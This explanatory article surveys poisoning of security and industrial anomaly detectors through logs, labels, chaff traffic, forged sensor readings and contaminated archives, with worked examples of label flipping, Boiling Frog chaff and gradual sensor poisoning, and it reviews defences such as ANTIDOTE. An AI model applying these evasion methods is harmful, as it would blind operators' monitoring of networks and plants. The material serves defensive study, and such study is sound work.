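# Upstream poisoning of AI training data through logs, alert labels and third-party datasets

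## How training data is poisoned before it reaches a model

A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples. A spam filter, for instance, learns from messages that people have marked as spam or not spam. Data poisoning means deliberately adding, changing or removing training data so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. The poisoning is upstream when it happens before the model's developer trains on the data, at the point where a machine records the data, someone labels it, a system stores it or an outside party supplies it.

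Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, date the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against a program that generated signatures for computer worms. An attack on spam filters followed in 2008. Their taxonomy, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes as AI 100-2, sorts attacks mainly by the attacker's goals and what the attacker controls. The American non-profit MITRE maintains the other common vocabulary, *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems.

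### One event, from log to model

Suppose a laptop in a company's accounts office runs a script at 02:14, and the script contacts a server that nobody in the company has used before. A monitoring program on the laptop logs the time, the user, the script's name and the server's address. A collector copies this log entry to a central store, along with a few million of that day's other entries. There, a detection rule or an existing model matches the entry against known signs of suspicious activity and raises an alert.

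The alert goes to the security operations centre (SOC), the team that reviews an organisation's security alerts. An analyst spends a few minutes on it, finds that the accounts office has new backup software, and closes the alert as a false alarm. This verdict is called the alert disposition, and the analyst recorded it to clear a queue. Some weeks later, a data engineer exports six months of closed alerts into a table that lists each event's details and its disposition. The disposition, in this case "benign", is now a label, the answer attached to a training example. The engineer adds recorded malware traffic that a vendor sold or a university posted. The developer trains a new version of the detector, tests it on rows held back from the same table, and ships it. The new version then determines which events become alerts, so it also affects what goes into the table for the next retraining.

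It is often hard to tell whether the analyst was right. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a MITRE research group, calls an attack technique ambiguous when the usual observable data is not enough to determine whether the intent was malicious. For example, backup software and a thief's script may both copy files to a remote server at night. Somebody has to judge from context, and the training table includes that judgment but not how uncertain it was.

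### Where an outsider can interfere

Attackers can poison training data as early as the log source, because anyone whose activity a system records can influence what its log contains. A visitor to a website adds lines to its log, and a stranger who tries to log in can choose the user name that the log records. An attacker who already controls a monitored laptop can do more, such as running dull, repetitive activity for weeks until it looks normal, or stopping the monitoring program. MITRE's definition of training data poisoning includes manipulating data-collection processes, and MITRE has a separate entry for attackers who reach the physical place where a system gathers its data.

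The Center for Threat-Informed Defense scores log sources on how well they help security teams detect intruders. Its six metrics include how precise the data is, how quickly it arrives, and how hard it would be for an adversary to evade detection. None of them measures how easily an outsider could insert false entries, so a log that scores well can still be poor training data.

Attackers can also poison the labels, which may come from an analyst, a user who presses a "report" button, antivirus software or a labelling firm. MITRE notes that organizations building private datasets often hire an outside labelling service, and that an adversary can change the labels there. An attacker may instead give the labeller input that it will misjudge.

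An attacker can also poison training data without access to the developer's systems, by publishing a dataset that the developer then downloads. According to *Publish Poisoned Datasets*, an entry in D3FEND, MITRE's companion catalogue of defences, this can be an entirely new dataset or a poisoned variant of an existing open one.

The standard check on a download is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if the file changes. A crude fingerprint for the numbers 3, 8 and 5 would be their sum, 16. If somebody changes the 8 to a 9, the sum becomes 17, which reveals the change. But if they also change the 3 to a 2, the sum is 16 again. Cryptographers design real hash functions so that nobody knows a practical way to find such a compensating change. One of them, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. Vassilev and colleagues recommend that dataset providers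 publish hashes of their data and that downloaders verify the data against them.

A matching hash shows that the downloaded file is the one the provider hashed. If the file already contained poisoned rows, the hash will still match. It will also match if someone replaces both the file and the published hash, which dataset signatures are meant to detect. To learn what happened before the file was hashed, the developer needs provenance, a record of where the data came from and who changed it. That record may not exist for a log entry or an analyst's verdict.

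### What the attacker wants and what the attacker changes

The broadest aim of poisoning is to reduce a model's accuracy overall. Vassilev and colleagues call this availability poisoning because it may make the model unusable. In the 2008 attack on spam filters, for example, the attackers wrote spam that contained long runs of words from legitimate email. A filter trained on those messages learned to associate ordinary words with spam and began to block legitimate mail. The model's owner usually notices damage on that scale in routine performance figures.

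Poisoning is harder to notice when the attacker wants only one specific error. The detector might pass one particular program and classify everything else correctly. NIST calls this targeted poisoning.

A backdoor is behaviour that a model learns from poisoned data and shows only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. According to the taxonomy, Gu and colleagues created the first backdoor in 2017. They added a small patch to some training images and changed the labels of those images to a class of their choosing. The trained classifier then put any image with the patch into that class. A backdoor requires more work from the attacker than the other aims do, because the attacker must influence the training data and later also get the trigger into the input. NIST classifies both backdoors and targeted poisoning as integrity violations, in which the model keeps running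 but produces the attacker's answer.

The simplest way to poison training data is to add examples. Removing examples can also work. MITRE D3FEND's *Poison AI/ML Training for Evasion*, which covers models that monitor security data, lists biased sampling that suppresses rare but critical signs of attack. Label flipping changes an example's label but not its content. It requires access to the labels but no knowledge of the model. An attacker with that access can easily cause a specific error by inserting a few examples labeled with the wrong answer they want the model to learn.

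Most outsiders cannot set the labels on training data, a restriction NIST calls the label limit. Attackers can work within it in two ways. Clean-label poisoning alters the content of training examples but leaves their labels correct. It typically takes more poisoned examples, but it suits malware datasets because anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform, and antivirus signatures or some other outside method supplies the label. In label spoofing, the attacker alters an example so that a trusted labelling system mislabels it.

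NIST's index of attacks has no entry for label spoofing. Its description of clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker controls the examples but not their labels, is broad enough to cover both attacks. The difference matters to defenders because a second, more accurate labeller can catch spoofed labels but has nothing to correct in a clean-label attack, where the labels are already right.

### Two flipped labels

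For example, a detector might look at a single number, the failed logins on one account in one hour, and flag every hour above some threshold. Training tries every possible threshold on ten labelled hours and keeps the one that makes the fewest mistakes. If all the thresholds between two neighbouring examples do equally well, the program picks the midpoint.

| Failed logins | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
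|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label | benign | benign | benign | benign | benign | malicious | malicious | malicious | malicious | malicious |
| After two flips | benign | benign | benign | benign | benign | benign | benign | malicious | malicious | malicious |

With the correct labels, any threshold between 5 and 8 failed logins fits every label, and training sets it at the midpoint, 6.5. If an attacker flips the labels of the hours with 8 and 9 failed logins, only thresholds between 9 and 10 fit every label, so the threshold moves to 9.5.

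Two error rates describe the harm. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the detector wrongly flags, and the false negative rate is the share of attacks that it misses. Suppose the next month has 20 harmless hours and 5 attacks. One harmless hour has 7 failed logins because an employee forgot a password over the holidays, and the other 19 have 5 or fewer. The attacks have 8, 8, 9, 10 and 12 failed logins. The clean detector wrongly flags the hour with 7, a false positive rate of 5%, and catches every attack. The poisoned detector has no false positives but misses three of the five attacks, a false negative rate of 60%. Overall accuracy falls only from 24 correct answers in 25 to 22, and a manager who tracked only false alarms would think the detector had improved.

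Testing on held-back data may not help either. The threshold of 9.5 matches every label in the poisoned table, and rows held back from that table would presumably have the same kind of wrong label.

The attacker's choice of labels also matters. If they had flipped the labels for the hours with 11 and 12 failed logins, 6.5 would still have been the best threshold, with two mistakes against three for the nearest alternative, and the attack would have had no effect. Vassilev and colleagues note that an attacker who wants to cause general damage may have to flip the labels on a large share of the data, and this is probably part of the reason. Real detectors weigh hundreds or thousands of features and have no single threshold, but training fits them to wrong labels in much the same way.

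Measuring a backdoor requires a third figure, the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in which the poisoned model does what the attacker intended. If 50 malicious files carry the trigger and the detector classifies 45 of them as benign, the rate is 90%. The same detector might misclassify only 2 of 50 malicious files without the trigger, a false negative rate of 4%. The detector's owner does not know the trigger, so would normally measure only the false negative rate on files without it.

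### Evasion and direct editing

An attacker who knows the clean threshold could keep to six failed logins an hour, fitting the input to the detector without changing the detector itself. NIST calls this evasion, and MITRE lists it as "Evade AI Model". An attacker with write access to the finished detector could instead edit its file to raise the threshold from 6.5 to 9.5. In a neural network, the equivalent is changing the weights, the numbers that training sets. NIST calls this model poisoning and separates it from data poisoning because it requires control of the model rather than the data, but MITRE's entry "Poison AI Model" covers both altered weights and training on bad data.

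An attack on a working system can later contaminate training data. The attack with six failed logins raises no alert, so if the engineer fills up the training table with unalerted events and marks them all benign, the attack becomes a wrongly labelled training example. Similarly, a web page with hidden instructions can attack a finished language model that reads the page while carrying out a task, which NIST calls indirect prompt injection. If a developer later collects the page for training, the same text may poison the training data.

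### Control without a break-in

A developer can secure the training table, the servers and the model file but still not control the events recorded in the table. The data has to include outside activity, because a detector trained without it would be useless. Other organisations often label and supply the data. Developers also retrain models frequently, and MITRE D3FEND notes that models trained on tainted data go into service as routine updates.

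Vassilev and colleagues write that poisoning is difficult to carry out in the real world because it requires control over the training process. But in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, Hershkovitz (2026) argues that the barrier is often lower than for conventional cyber operations, since attackers may only need to leave corrupted material where future systems are likely to pick it up.

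NIST's own list of real incidents supports Hershkovitz on the question of access. In 2016, Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in under 24 hours by talking to it. Around the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to shift Gmail's spam filter, and others submitted altered ransomware samples that reached the file-scanning service VirusTotal. NIST describes no break-in at the developer in any of these cases. The attackers used channels open to any user and relied on the model being updated with what they sent.

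MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) introduced a scale for the evidence behind each technique. The lowest grade is "Feasible", for techniques that have worked in research, followed by "Demonstrated" and then "Realized". Training data poisoning and the compromise of supplied data are both graded "Realized", while access to the physical place where data is collected is graded "Demonstrated". The grades apply to whole techniques, so they do not prove that attackers have used every route that a definition covers.

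NIST's caution still has some merit, because getting data into the pipeline is not enough to control the result. An outsider usually cannot see which entries the engineer exported, how small a share of them the outsider supplied, or when the model will next be retrained.

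## Network traffic measurements: the Abilene experiments

Some detectors train without labels. An anomaly detector learns from past records what normal activity looks like and flags departures from it, so anyone who contributes to that activity also influences what the detector treats as normal. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, measured how much an attacker could gain from this, using data from Abilene, a backbone network that mainly served American universities. Their attacker wants to send a denial-of-service attack, a flood of traffic meant to overwhelm its target, across the network without raising an alarm. In the week before the attack, the attacker sends junk traffic, or chaff, along the route the flood will take.

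The attacker sends chaff traffic, the routers count it correctly, and the unedited log holds the correct totals. Nelson (2010) gives the fullest account of the work in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*. The attacker controls customers' machines or a router at one entry point, and can add traffic but cannot delay or drop other people's traffic or falsify the volume reports that the detector uses. A hash of the log would therefore match, and a provenance record would correctly name the router that counted the traffic.

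### How the detector works

Lakhina, Crovella and Diot proposed the detector in *Diagnosing Network-Wide Traffic Anomalies* (2004). A backbone network consists of sites, where traffic enters and leaves, and links between them. A flow is all the traffic that enters at one particular site and leaves at another, and a single link carries many flows. An operator looking for floods would ideally watch each flow, but measuring flows at every entry point takes a lot of resources. Lakhina and colleagues instead used the total volume on each link, which routers already report. However, a sharp spike in one flow can be almost invisible in the total for a busy link.

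The detector gets around this by looking at all the links together. It starts with a table of traffic volumes that has one row for each time interval and one column for each link. It subtracts each column's average, so the entries show how far each link was above or below its average volume. Then it finds the direction in which the rows vary most. A direction is a fixed combination of links, such as "links 1 and 2 rise by the same amount while link 3 stays the same". If Y is the centred table, the first direction is the vector v of length 1 that makes ‖Yv‖ as large as possible. Each later direction is the one with the most remaining variation at right angles to all the earlier ones. This procedure is principal component analysis (PCA), and the directions are the principal components.

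Traffic on different links tends to rise and fall together, so a few components can describe most of its variation. Lakhina and colleagues found that three or four captured the vast majority of the variation on networks with more than 40 links. Rubinstein and colleagues used four. The "normal" subspace contains every pattern of link volumes that a mixture of those four components can reproduce.

The detector splits each new measurement into the part that the four components can reproduce and the remainder, called the residual. It raises an alarm if the squared length of the residual exceeds a threshold. Ordinary daytime growth leaves a small residual because it increases traffic on many links in the usual proportions, while a flood along one route leaves a large residual because it increases traffic on a few links out of proportion to the rest. Because traffic patterns drift, the operator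 retrains the detector every week on recent traffic.

### How chaff rotates the normal subspace

Two links are enough to show the attack. Suppose links A and B carry the following volumes over four hours, and the attacker's route uses only link B.

| Hour | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link A | 8 | 9 | 11 | 12 |
| Link B, clean | 8 | 9 | 11 | 12 |
| Chaff on link B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Link B, poisoned | 8 | 9 | 12 | 16 |

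On a graph with link A along the bottom and link B up the side, the clean hours lie on a line at 45 degrees. That line is the first principal component, and with two links it is the only one the detector keeps. In this example, the alarm threshold is a squared residual of 10. In an average hour, a flood that adds 6 units to link B produces the point (10, 16). Its squared distance from the line is 18, so the detector raises an alarm.

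Now the attacker sends the chaff. The busiest hour becomes (12, 16), with a squared residual of 8 under the clean detector, which is below the threshold. After retraining on the poisoned hours, the average for link B is 11.25 instead of 10, and the line of greatest variation has tilted from 45 to about 64 degrees, towards link B's axis. The same flood now has a squared residual of about 4.5 and raises no alarm. (A real detector would also recalculate its threshold, which this example leaves at 10.)

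The tilt comes from the uneven timing of the chaff. If the attacker had spread the same 5 units evenly over the four hours, link B's average would have risen just as much, but the line would have stayed at 45 degrees. The flood's squared residual would be about 11.3, still enough for an alarm. PCA finds the direction of greatest variance, so the attacker has to add variance, and raising the peaks does this with the least chaff.

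### The 2008 experiments

Abilene had 12 sites and 15 two-way links between them. Counting each direction separately and adding an entry and an exit link for each site gives 54 "virtual" links. Measuring these every five minutes produces 2,016 rows of data a week. Rubinstein and colleagues trained the detector on a week of this traffic with chaff added, then tested it on floods in the following week.

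They compared two ways of choosing c(t), the amount of chaff to add at time t. Under the method they call Scaled Bernoulli, the attacker in effect tosses a coin:

c(t) = 0 or θ, with equal probability

Under Add-More-If-Bigger, the attacker watches the link where their traffic enters the network:

c(t) = (y(t) − ȳ)^θ

Here y(t) is the volume on that link at time t and ȳ is its average for the week. In Nelson's version of the formula, the attacker adds nothing when the volume is below a chosen level, typically the average. In both methods, θ controls the strength of the attack, and the two-link example used Add-More-If-Bigger with θ = 2. The coin toss requires no knowledge of the network, while Add-More-If-Bigger requires only the current volume on one link, which an attacker could measure from a compromised router or get by intercepting the network's own reports.

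With clean training data, the detector had a false negative rate of 4%. This rate doubled when Add-More-If-Bigger chaff raised the average volume on the poisoned links by 4%, and reached 24% when the chaff raised volume by 10%. Adding chaff by coin toss raised the rate less for the same volume.

Nelson's later figures for the same network are somewhat worse for the defender. The false negative rate rose from 3.67% to 28% at the same 10% increase. Nelson used the two consecutive weeks in which the clean detector had missed the fewest floods. The exact percentage evidently depends on details of the test, but the rise is large in both sets of figures, at six- to eightfold.

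Nelson simulated floods in real traffic by replacing the volume of one flow in one five-minute interval with a large spike and checking for an alarm. Repeating this for all 144 flows and all 2,016 intervals gave about 290,000 floods. Every spike was the same size, whatever the flow's normal volume, which made detectors easier to compare, but a real attacker would not choose the size that way. Even without poisoning, the detector was weak on the two flows between Chicago and Los Angeles, because the normal subspace already pointed largely in their direction. Poisoning gave an attacker a reasonable chance of evading detection on any flow they chose, without relying on the target happening to be one of those two.

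Nelson also calculated what an attacker could do with knowledge of all traffic on every link, including future traffic, and the ability to add chaff anywhere. No real attacker has these powers. With a 10% increase in traffic volume, this attacker evaded detection 38% of the time, and an attacker watching a single link achieves most of that success rate. In Nelson's approximate solution, the best place to add chaff was the target flow itself, rather than one of the giant flows that dominate the principal components and share links with the target.

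The operator cannot fix this by adjusting the threshold. A lower threshold catches more floods but raises more false alarms, and Nelson found that 10% chaff made this trade-off much worse across the range of thresholds. At 20% chaff, the detector was close to random guessing. Rubinstein and colleagues found that keeping more principal components did not help.

PCA-based detection is fragile even when nobody is attacking it. In *Sensitivity of PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection*, Ringberg, Soule and colleagues studied two backbone networks and found the detector difficult to tune in practice. According to Nelson, their study also showed that routing failures can contaminate the normal subspace by accident. The Abilene numbers therefore measure the weakness of one popular method and are a poor guide to anomaly detectors in general.

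### Boiling the frog

A 10% jump in traffic within one week might attract attention, but weekly retraining lets an attacker spread the change over several weeks. Rubinstein and colleagues named this strategy Boiling Frog, after the folk tale about a frog in slowly heated water. Each week the current detector discards the intervals it flags, and the operator trains the next detector on the rest. The attacker begins with so little chaff that nearly all of it gets through. The next detector then tolerates slightly more traffic along the target route, so the attacker can send more chaff the following week.

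When the attacker increased the volume on the poisoned links by 5% a week, the chance of evasion reached 50% after three weeks. Nelson estimates that an attacker with only one week would need an increase of roughly 18% to do as well. Three increases of 5% compound to nearly 16%, so the patient attacker ends up sending almost as much extra traffic but avoids a conspicuous jump. Growth of 15% a week raised the false negative rate above 70% in three weeks, while growth of 2% a week raised it above 50% within ten. Screening did little to stop the slower schedules, since the detector rejected only about 5% of their chaff.

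Nelson ran these multi-week tests on simulated traffic, generated from a model of Abilene's daily and weekly cycles. The six months of real data varied so much that the detector often performed poorly from one week to the next even without poisoning. Nelson argues that steady traffic gives the detector its best conditions, so an attack that works there should also work in messier ones. That is plausible for the detector, but an attacker on a real network would also have to plan around a baseline that shifts for reasons unrelated to the attack, and the 50% figure does not include that difficulty. Later researchers have tried gradual poisoning on neural-network detectors that retrain on sensor readings.

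### ANTIDOTE

In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) proposed a defence that keeps the detector's overall design but replaces the statistics inside it. ANTIDOTE looks for directions with a large median absolute deviation (MAD) instead of a large variance. The MAD of a set of numbers is the median of their distances from their median. Variance is the average of squared deviations, so a few extreme values can dominate it.

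In the two-link example, the chaff nearly doubles the standard deviation of link B, from 1.8 to 3.6, but raises its MAD only from 1.5 to 2. If the attacker had added 400 units in the busiest hour instead of 4, the MAD would still be 2. An attacker must control half of the data to make the MAD arbitrarily large, and no measure of spread has a higher threshold.

Nobody knows an efficient way to find the best directions exactly, so ANTIDOTE uses PCA-Grid, an approximate search that Croux and colleagues published in 2007. The search tries a range of angles between its current best direction and each link's axis, keeps the best one, and repeats over a narrower range. ANTIDOTE also centres the data on a type of median instead of the average.

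The new components required a new threshold because the original formula, combined with PCA-Grid, set the threshold so low that the detector would have flagged far too much normal traffic. That formula is based on the assumption that residuals follow a bell curve, but Nelson found that real residuals included more extreme values than a bell curve would produce. ANTIDOTE instead fits a Laplace distribution, which has longer tails. It uses the median and the MAD for the fit so that chaff has less influence on the threshold as well.

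Against Add-More-If-Bigger chaff, ANTIDOTE missed about half as many floods as the original detector at any given volume. At a 10% increase in traffic, its trade-off between missed floods and false alarms stayed close to that on clean data. It did better than PCA on most of the 144 flows, and where PCA did better, both were nearly perfect. In the multi-week simulations with growth of 1% or 2% a week, the attacker's chance of evasion was still below 20% after ten weeks. At 5% and 15% a week, evasion peaked after a few weeks but then fell, because the rising volume made the chaff easier to recognise and ANTIDOTE rejected more of it before retraining.

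On clean traffic, ANTIDOTE performed slightly worse than PCA, by a margin that Nelson considers insignificant. The larger problem is that ANTIDOTE can still miss many floods under poisoning, even though it roughly halves PCA's miss rate. If PCA misses 28% of floods at a given level of chaff, ANTIDOTE would miss about 14%, well above the 3.67% that PCA misses without poisoning.

The coin-toss chaff was also as effective against ANTIDOTE as against PCA, although its effect was small in both cases. This chaff shifts about half of the intervals by the same amount, and a method that relies on the majority works poorly when the data form two groups of equal size. The all-knowing attack, the strongest against PCA, was the weakest against ANTIDOTE. Its chaff was optimised for PCA, so this result is weak evidence about what an attacker could do with chaff designed for ANTIDOTE. Nelson lists the worst-case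 attack on ANTIDOTE as an open question.

### When poisoning cannot succeed

Experiments can only test the attacks that somebody thought of. Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, instead proved limits on what even the best attack can achieve, for a simpler detector. This detector stores a centre c, the average of n past data points, and raises an alarm when a new point x is more than a fixed distance r away:

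‖x − c‖ > r

The detector is "online" because it updates its centre after every point it accepts, and it discards the points it rejects. Kloft and Laskov describe the attacker as having permission to append to the training data but not to overwrite it, which was also the attacker's position on Abilene. They assume that the attacker always knows the detector's exact state.

The attacker wants the detector to accept a malicious input that lies outside the radius. Their best move at each step is to send a point at the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of that input. This shifts the centre and the edge slightly towards the input, and the attacker sends the next point from the new edge. Let D be the distance the centre has moved in the attacker's direction, measured in radii, and i the number of poisoned points so far.

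If the detector remembers every point it has ever accepted, each new one counts for less than the one before. The i-th poisoned point moves the centre by 1/(n + i), and adding up these shrinking steps gives

D ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

Starting from 1,000 clean points, the attacker needs at least 1,719 poisoned points to move the centre by one radius and more than 19,000 to move it by three. The number needed grows exponentially with the distance. But a detector that never discards old points also adapts more and more slowly to legitimate changes, even though the purpose of updating it was to adapt to them.

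With a fixed memory of n points, each new point displaces an old one and always has the same weight. Kloft and Laskov show that the centre then moves at a constant rate:

D = i/n

A shift of three radii now takes 3,000 points instead of 19,000, and Kloft and Laskov conclude that such a detector is not secure. This formula is exact when the detector discards the average of its stored points, and holds on average when it discards one at random. Kloft and Laskov also examined a rule that discards the stored point most similar to the new one, which might preserve variety, but it did not help much. In tests on real web requests, an attacker could get each of 20 exploits (inputs that make a vulnerable program run the attacker's code) accepted by sending enough points to overwrite between 2% and 35% of the training data.

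All of this assumes that the attacker sends every new point. In practice honest traffic arrives as well, and it pulls the centre back. Suppose that a share ν of the new points comes from the attacker. Each of their points pushes the centre outwards with the force of a full radius, and each honest point pulls it back in proportion to how far it has already moved. The expected change per point is

(ν − (1 − ν)D) / n

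This reaches zero when D = ν/(1 − ν), so on average the centre never moves further than that, however long the attack lasts. An attacker who supplies 5% of the points can move the centre by at most 0.053 radii, and one who supplies 20% can move it by at most 0.25 radii. The attack is infeasible if the malicious input lies further outside the boundary than the centre can move.

There is a gap in this protection. As the centre moves, some honest points fall outside the radius, the detector rejects them, and they no longer pull it back. The attack then speeds up. Kloft and Laskov close the gap with a limit α on the false positive rate. If the rate exceeds α, the operator stops the updates and restores a safe earlier state. The ceiling on D becomes

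(ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

For an attacker with 5% of the points and a 0.5% limit on false positives, this is 0.058 radii, only slightly above the 0.053 from the simpler formula.

A test of the theory used ten days of web requests to a German research institute. The 20 exploits lay between 0.058 and 0.179 radii outside the boundary, so the theory predicts that an attacker needs between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the exploit. Simulations closely matched these predictions. For the most distant exploit, poisoning failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%. For the nearest, it failed with 4.5% and succeeded with 6%.

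The guarantee therefore depends on the attacker's share staying below the critical value and on someone monitoring the false positive rate. Sending a tenth of all requests would be expensive and conspicuous on a busy website, but on a quiet one it might take only a single rented server. The proof also requires clean data at the start, a fixed radius, and honest traffic that stays centred on the same point. The last condition is hard to rely on because operators retrain detectors precisely when normal traffic is changing. If honest traffic happens to drift towards the malicious input, the attacker has less far to shift the detector.

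The bounds also do not transfer directly to Abilene. Each web request comes from either the attacker or somebody else, so a small attacker contributes few data points. Each row of Abilene's table, however, is the sum of everyone's traffic over five minutes, so an attacker responsible for a tenth of the volume on a link can alter any row they choose. Limiting the attacker's share of the volume therefore does not limit the share of the training data they can alter. Add-More-If-Bigger, for example, changes every row in which the entry link is busier than average.

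## Sensor records and system logs that detectors retrain on

The chaff on Abilene was real traffic, and the routers counted it correctly. An attacker who controls the recording device, or the system that stores its records, can also add fake events and delete real ones.

### Staged, forged and suppressed events

A staged event is a real event that the attacker causes so that it will appear in the log. For example, an attacker who wants the accounts laptop's 02:14 connection to an unfamiliar server to look routine could have a harmless script contact the same server every night for a month. This requires only an ordinary user account, and staging events on a public website requires no account. The log is accurate, so the only trace is the events themselves, in this case thirty connections with no business purpose.

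Forging means recording an event that did not happen or changing the record of one that did. The attacker must control the sensor or reporting program, control its connection to the collector, or have write access to the stored records. If they change an entry after storage, it will differ from any earlier copy. If the device sent a false entry, no true copy exists, and the forgery shows up only if it conflicts with other evidence. For example, a laptop might report a connection that the office firewall did not log.

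An attacker can suppress events by stopping the monitoring program, blocking its messages or deleting its entries. This usually takes administrator rights or control of the network connection, and it leaves a gap that is noticeable only if somebody expected an entry there. Overloading a logging system can also make it lose entries. In *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025) stress-tested existing systems, which lost between 31% and 98% of their entries. An attacker who can keep a machine busy enough might therefore suppress entries without tampering with the logger.

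Forging records can take little effort. *How to attack distributed machine learning via online training* (Kirichenko, Karpuk and Marchal, 2020) describes an attack on a detector that learns from 247 real computers. Each computer sends a daily table counting which programs started which others. A central server adds up the tables and scores each pair by comparing how often it occurs with how often each program occurs separately. For instance, Microsoft Word starting a command prompt is suspicious because both programs are common but the combination is rare.

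The attacker controls one computer and inflates the count for one pair of programs in its table. If either program was fairly uncommon, a few hundred or a few thousand forged launches were enough to make the pair look normal on all 247 computers. An average computer reports about 91,000 launches a day, so the extra ones do not stand out. The attacker has to guess what the other computers will report, but adding a 20% margin made the attack work on every pair tested. Actually launching the programs would be riskier than forging the counts, because each launch could raise the alert that the attacker is trying to avoid.

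### False readings in a water plant

Factories and water plants use industrial control systems, in which sensors report to small computers, called controllers, that operate the pumps and valves. An anomaly detector can monitor the same readings. Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, studied an attacker who can make a sensor report any value. In a typical attack, the sensor on a full tank reports a low water level, so the controller keeps filling the tank until it overflows. The controller and the detector receive the same reading, so the attacker cannot send a false one to the controller and a harmless one to the detector.

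The detector is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a short series of readings and then reconstructs them. Because it was trained on normal operation, it reconstructs normal readings well and unusual ones badly. It raises an alarm when the reconstruction error on any sensor stays above a threshold, here 0.2 on a scale where the normal range has a width of 1. Only readings that raise no alarm are used for retraining, so the attacker has to shift the readings toward the planned attack in small steps, as in the Boiling Frog strategy. Kravchik and Shabtai assumed that the attacker knows the detector's weights and retraining schedule.

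They tested two ways to choose the steps. Interpolation starts with the normal signal and tries a signal halfway to the planned attack. If that raises an alarm, it tries a smaller step. Once the detector accepts a step and retrains on it, the search continues from there. If the true level is 0.8 and the attacker wants to report 0, the first attempt is 0.4, and the first accepted value might be 0.65. The other method, back-gradient optimisation, runs the training calculation in reverse to work out how a small change in the poison would affect the retrained detector's error on the planned attack.

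At first, neither method worked well. Kravchik and Shabtai used recordings from SWaT, a scaled-down water treatment plant in Singapore, and tried to hide ten attacks on its sensors. They could not hide any at full size. When they made the attacks smaller, four got past the detector, but adding two related sensors to the detector's input stopped three of those. The fourth was so small that the detector missed it even without poisoning, and poisoning could not hide it once they lowered the detection threshold to 0.1.

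Kravchik and Shabtai attribute this robustness partly to physics. A tank's level depends on the water flowing in and out, so a false level conflicts with the flow meter's readings. Many of the attacks also used extreme values, such as a reading of 1.8 when the highest value in training was 1. And the network was small, so it was hard to change its response to the attack without causing false alarms on normal data.

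The extended study, *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022), had much less reassuring results. It tested seven SWaT attacks against detectors that modelled three or four related signals. When the detector examined two readings at a time, interpolation hid all seven attacks, six of them with no more than three poison samples. When it examined 30 at a time, interpolation hid six attacks with 5 to 39 samples each. In 2020, a detector modelling the same four signals had blocked two of those six attacks.

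The cause of the reversal is unclear. SWaT does not record the true readings during an attack, so the researchers rebuilt the attacks by altering normal data. They also changed the data scaling and training settings. Whatever the cause, related sensors are evidently a less dependable defence than the first study suggested.

The attack also takes longer than the sample counts suggest, because each sample covers at least one full cycle of the signal. Many attacks needed more poison than there was original training data. The attacker's knowledge of the detector matters too. Poison designed for the autoencoder failed in all 70 tests against a different type of network, although it reduced that network's error on the attack.

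### When the plant reacts to the poison

Recorded data doesn't show how a plant would respond to a false reading, so Kravchik and colleagues repeated the attack on the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulation of a chemical plant. In one of their attacks, a flow sensor reads too high for nearly three hours. The controller responds by closing a valve, and liquid builds up behind it. When the sensor reports the true flow again, which is now too low, the controller opens the valve wide. The liquid floods the next vessel, and the plant shuts down.

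Poison samples are milder versions of the same false signal, so they also disturb the plant. They change other sensors' readings, which may raise an alarm, and they can shut the plant down too early. The researchers trained one model to predict how the other sensors would respond and another to predict shutdowns. The attacker sent poison only when a shutdown was unlikely, and launched the attack only when the predicted chance of a shutdown was above 80%.

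With this help, 4 to 11 poison samples were enough for each of four attacks. The attacks raised between 73 and 349 alerts without poisoning, but after poisoning three raised none and the fourth raised 7 immediately before the shutdown, too late to help. However, the attacker could practice on the simulator without limit, and one of the shutdown predictors used data from more than 19,000 trials. An attacker targeting a real plant would need a similarly good model of that plant.

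The defender has some simple countermeasures. Lowering the alarm threshold made poisoning harder, and on SWaT the threshold could be as low as 0.05 without causing false alarms. Examining longer series of readings also helped, with a small loss of accuracy. Running two detectors, one on short series and one on long, worked better than either alone. In a test on artificial signals, hiding one attack took 5 samples against the short-series detector, 3 against the long-series one and 12 against both together. For a larger attack, it took 8, 5 and 62.

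### Contaminated archives

Many operators train offline on an archive that no live detector has screened. Attack recordings can end up in the "normal" part of an archive because somebody forgot a label, misaligned the times or merged the wrong files. An intruder could also put them there. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) tested how 11 detectors cope with attack recordings in their "normal" training data. The test also used SWaT data, with about 450,000 rows of 44 measurements each.

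They contaminated the normal training data in three ways: adding randomly chosen attack rows, adding the attack rows closest to the average normal row, and adding random noise to some normal rows. They added or altered rows equal to 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the clean training set. The table shows each detector's F1 score with clean data and the largest drop in that score under any of these conditions. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a detector catches most attacks and raises few false alarms.

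| Detector | What it measures | Clean F1 | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Reconstruction error over 30 rows in sequence | 0.881 | 0.442 |
| Local outlier factor | Density of data compared with nearby points | 0.876 | 0.660 |
| Angle-based detection | Angles to nearby points | 0.874 | 0.674 |
| Autoencoder | Reconstruction error for one row | 0.867 | 0.302 |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance to the fifth-closest training row | 0.848 | 0.648 |
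| One-class SVM | Position relative to a boundary around normal data | 0.814 | 0.068 |
| PCA | Distance from the main directions of variation | 0.813 | 0.045 |
| Histograms | Rarity of each sensor's value | 0.771 | 0.007 |
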